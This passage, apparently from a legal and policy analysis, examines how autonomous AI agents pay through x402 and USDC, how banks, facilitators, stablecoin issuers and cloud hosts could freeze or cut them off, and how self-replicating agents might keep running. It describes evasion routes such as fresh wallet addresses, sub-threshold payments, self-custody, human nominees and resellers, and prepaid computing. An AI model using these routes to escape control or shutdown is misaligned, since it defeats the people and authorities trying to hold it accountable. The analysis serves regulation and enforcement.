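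The facilitator can refuse a payment at step 4. Coinbase's facilitator declines payments involving sanctioned or high-risk addresses. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the largest facilitator on the Base blockchain handled about 64% of x402 payments there, and the largest on Solana handled 68%. The leader on Base is probably Coinbase, which reports more than 100 million transactions across the two networks. An order to one American company could therefore interrupt most of the traffic.

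The interruption might not last. According to the *Facilitator* page of x402's documentation, the facilitator is optional and holds no funds. A seller can check the authorisation and submit the payment itself, or switch to another facilitator. Ling and colleagues identified about 30 facilitators on Base. A creditor also has no balance to collect from the facilitator.

Circle has more power than the facilitator because it can block the agent's address in the USDC contract, which makes the payment fail no matter who submits it. If Circle acts between steps 4 and 5, the seller has done the work without being paid but can still withhold the image. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge 2026), an analysis for TRM Labs, found that 99.6% of the money spent through x402 was in USDC. Sellers are free to accept other tokens, but a blocked agent would currently find few that do.

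The seller can turn away any buyer, but it sees only an address, and an agent can create a new one in a fraction of a second. Privy points out that a blocklist doesn't catch new addresses. If the agent funds the new address from the old one, a blockchain research firm can trace the money and warn the seller. But there may be nothing to connect the two addresses if one of the agent's own customers pays it at the new one.

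The payments are also harder to notice because they are so small. Hodge observes that they fall below nearly every value threshold that compliance teams use, but exceed nearly every count threshold. An agent would have to buy 200,000 satellite images to spend $10,000. Alerts for large payments would therefore miss this spending, and alerts for frequent payments would constantly flag honest agents too.

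### How much agents spend this way

Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. More than 87% of them were for less than ten cents. According to Grigera Naón, a developer typically puts USDC in the agent's wallet and lets the agent spend it without asking for approval. In late 2025, the median time between a new wallet's first deposit and its first payment was 73 days. By the third quarter of 2026, it had fallen to 18 minutes.

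Most of these payments were probably not agents buying things. Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, over 280 days ending in June 2026. In 21% of them, the money demonstrably ended up where it started, usually because a wallet was paying itself. Three wallets made some 27 million such payments, almost all in a single month. In another 64%, the payer and the recipient belonged to the same linked group of wallets. Those payments might reflect a wallet company's internal bookkeeping, but they aren't evidence of independent customers.

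Facilitators pay the network fees, so a person can inflate the number of payments at almost no cost to themselves. Reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost about $356,000 in fees. Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 to independent buyers paying a service in Coinbase's public catalogue, but independent trade could total as much as $20.3 million because many recipients are unidentified.

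Hodge tried to estimate the agents' share directly. He started with $52.7 million in payments on three blockchains and removed self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with few buyers, which left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that appeared to come from agents, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million in 16 months. He looked for buyers who pay varying prices, so he may have missed agents that buy the same thing every day. A rival system from Stripe and Tempo is newer and smaller. Visa, which contributed to it, reports that the system handled about $25,000 in its first few weeks in 2026.

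Few agents would therefore lose anything they depend on if x402 were cut off today. The companies behind it expect more agents to come to depend on it, and its design will be harder to change once thousands of sellers rely on it.

### Cards and bank accounts

Four of the largest American banks turn away outside agents that log in with a customer's password, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). So far, these banks let agents look at accounts but not make payments on their own. In November JPMorgan also began blocking agents from shopping with credit cards that customers had given them, as PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports. Some smaller banks are more open to agents, according to Yang's *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*.

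Uncertainty about refunds may explain some of this caution. American rules protect consumers against electronic transfers that someone else makes from their account without authority. It is unsettled whether giving an agent a password counts as authorising its payments, according to Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, an article from the law firm Fenwick. It is also unclear who pays if the agent ignores its instructions. If a customer asks for one plane ticket and the agent buys six, the bank might have to refund the other five.

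Other firms have designed accounts for agents. Mercury, a financial technology company, now offers cards that give an agent its own payment credential, so it doesn't have to use a person's (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards*, 2026). Ant International has introduced a business account from which agents can pay within set permissions. The customer is the business that opens the account, so the headline of PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) is misleading about ownership.

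These products are close to ideal for creditors, who can levy the business's account in the usual way. Because the agent has its own card, the provider can also cancel that card while the company goes on paying its staff. If the agent had copied its owner's card number instead, the bank would have to cancel the owner's card too.

Some supervisors want banks to check the agent as well as the customer. Singapore's central bank wants banks to verify an agent's identity, permissions and risk limits before it moves money (PYMNTS, *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*, 2026). Hong Kong has begun testing ways to make these checks (PYMNTS, *Hong Kong Tests ‘Know Your Agent’ Controls in Payment Workflows*, 2026). Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, calls this "know your agent", after the "know your customer" rules that banks already follow (Gordon, *‘Know your agent’*,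 2026).

Such checks would help an investigator work out which of a company's agents made a payment and who had authorised it. They would be a considerable change for banks. Two industry figures in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) argue that banks did not build their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer.

### Who the customer is when nobody is behind the agent

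Federal rules define a bank's customer as a person who opens an account, and require the bank to obtain a name, an address and an identification number. For a company, the bank must generally also identify an individual with significant responsibility for running it. An agent acting only for itself cannot satisfy these rules. Either someone else opens the account and becomes the customer, or the agent gets an account by deception and the bank can close it when it finds out.

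The rules for cryptocurrency are less clear. Under the Treasury's 2013 guidance, an agent that buys satellite images with its own USDC resembles a "user", who doesn't have to register. If it swapped other agents' bitcoin for USDC and charged a fee, it would resemble an "exchanger", who has to register and identify customers. But the guidance defines both as persons. If a developer runs the exchange business through her agent, she is the obvious person to register. If no person runs the business, nobody has to register, and regulators would have to concentrate on the firms the agent deals with.

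A facilitator's customer is the seller, so identifying that customer wouldn't reveal the buyer. Coinbase, for example, could know who sells the satellite images without knowing who buys them. Hodge adds that public registries let people declare that they own an agent's address, but registration is voluntary, nobody verifies the claims, and most participants haven't registered.

Regulation can also discourage companies from keeping the power to stop a payment. Klungness and colleagues explain that American money-transmission law depends on who controls the funds. A company that shares control of an agent's keys, or can pause and redirect its payments, is more likely to need a licence in every state where it operates than one whose software only carries out payments the user has already authorised. A start-up could therefore save a lot of money by designing a wallet it cannot freeze. Developers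 had a similar incentive to give up control after the Tornado Cash ruling. Lawmakers could weaken the licensing incentive by making licences cheaper for firms that keep the ability to stop payments in an emergency.

Some people value crypto payments because they avoid these checks. Allen and colleagues list "avoidance of the human-ownership model" of traditional finance as one reason such payments hold promise for agents. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) expects agents to experiment first with lending and trading programs on blockchains, because a bank or broker would have to check their identity and open accounts for them. He doesn't argue that avoiding these steps makes the blockchain programs safer.

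From 10 July 2027, the European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will make identity checks harder to avoid by forbidding banks and crypto companies to keep anonymous crypto accounts, or accounts that help customers conceal their transactions. An agent could then use a European exchange only through a customer whom the exchange had identified. For transfers above €1,000 to or from a self-custody wallet, European exchanges must already check whether their customer controls the wallet.

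However, the regulation doesn't ban self-custody. It exempts companies that supply wallet software or hardware without having access to the coins. An agent that earned USDC, kept its own key and paid sellers through x402 could keep doing so in Paris after July 2027. The new rule would affect it only when it, or someone it paid, tried to exchange the tokens for euros at a regulated firm.

### Identity checks and self-copying agents

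Identity checks also affect whether an agent can rent computers to run copies of itself. In *RepliBench* (2025), Black and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute tested five models on 86 tasks related to self-copying and found that identity checks were among the main obstacles. Many people took this as reassurance that a runaway agent would have trouble covering its own costs.

That reassurance is now out of date. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that success rates on its self-replication tests, which included simplified identity checks, had risen from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute still thought the models of the time were unlikely to complete the whole sequence undetected in the real world, but models have improved a great deal since.

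Whether an AI agent can pass an identity check depends as much on the strength of the check as on the agent's skill. A website that asks only for a name and an email address will stop almost no one. A bank may compare a live face with a passport, and the passport with official records. Even a very intelligent agent has neither a face nor a passport, so it would need a forgery good enough to fool the bank or a real person willing to help.

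### Refusing to sell computing power

An agent needs processors to keep running, and somebody has to supply them. This makes it more vulnerable to being cut off than a human fugitive, who can live cheaply on cash for years. An agent that holds $3.3 million in bitcoin and spends $200 a day on computing has enough money for about 45 years, but if every supplier refused to serve it, it would stop running when its last contract ended.

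A hosting company can cut off an agent even when the agent's key is in a secure enclave and its savings are in bitcoin, because refusing service requires neither the key nor an issuer who can freeze the funds. The company can often act without a court, since hosting contracts usually let it end service to customers who break its rules. If the agent relies on a commercial language model, the model's provider can also cut it off, but an agent running a model that anyone can download needs only the hardware.

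Refusing to host an agent works only if nearly every host does it, because one willing host can keep the agent running. Cloud companies generally aren't required to identify customers as banks are, but many ask for a payment card, so the purchase relies on the card issuer's identity checks. Those checks are absent when a host accepts crypto and requires no account, as some sellers of access to AI models do.

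The networks that rent out processors for crypto tokens are smaller than they appear. Wu reports that io.net lists 327,000 registered devices, but only about 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day. The Akash network earned about $1 million from customers in the first quarter of 2025. Chutes, part of the Bittensor network, pays its suppliers tokens worth 20 to 40 times what it collects from customers, so its current prices may not last.

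These networks could still keep a small agent running. An agent that needed eight processors could plausibly find them among 2,000, but an operation that wanted to run 10,000 copies of itself would have to go to large data centres, where a sudden order from an unknown customer attracts more attention. The networks are also improving: in early 2026, more than 70 independent operators on Bittensor jointly trained a language model that matched some commercially used open models on standard tests. For now, a refusal by the big cloud companies would probably do more to limit an agent's size than to shut it down.

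Authorities could put pressure on the remaining hosts through the exchanges they use. A host who accepts bitcoin for processor time still has to pay for electricity and rent, usually in ordinary money. If an exchange, at the authorities' request, threatened to close the account of any host that served a particular agent, many hosts would stop serving it. This would work poorly against hosts who could pay those bills in crypto, or who lived in countries whose exchanges ignored the request. The authorities would also need to know which server the agent is running on, and an x402 payment shows only the seller's wallet address.

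Even agents that pay in crypto can depend on a few large cloud companies without choosing to. Wu reports that when Amazon's cloud service failed in October 2025, Coinbase went down within minutes, while Bitcoin and Ethereum kept running. During such an outage, an agent with its own key would still control its coins, but it could have trouble spending them if it relied on Coinbase to process its payments.

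An agent can get around a refusal of service more easily through a human intermediary than through any payment technology. If a student rents a server in her own name and runs the agent on it, the host sees an ordinary customer with a valid card. But a court can order her to stop, as it can any nominee. A reseller that rents processors for 500 customers is a harder case, because the host may be unable to tell which customer is the agent, and closing the reseller's account would also cut off the other 499.

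An agent with enough money could also prepare for a refusal by paying for a year of computing in advance, which would delay the effect by up to a year, or by getting a company to buy machines for it. The machines would still need a building and electricity, and police could seize them from the company that owned them.

Cutting off an agent's computing, like unplugging its server, does not by itself repay the people it owes. A supplier might do better to continue service only if the agent pays its debt. If an agent with $3.3 million had cheated a customer of $40,000 and planned for the future, it would have good reason to pay the $40,000 and keep running. This would give a court something like the pressure that jail puts on a human debtor. Nobody appears to have tried this. It would fail if the agent could find another host for less than it owed, or if it had been instructed never to pay.
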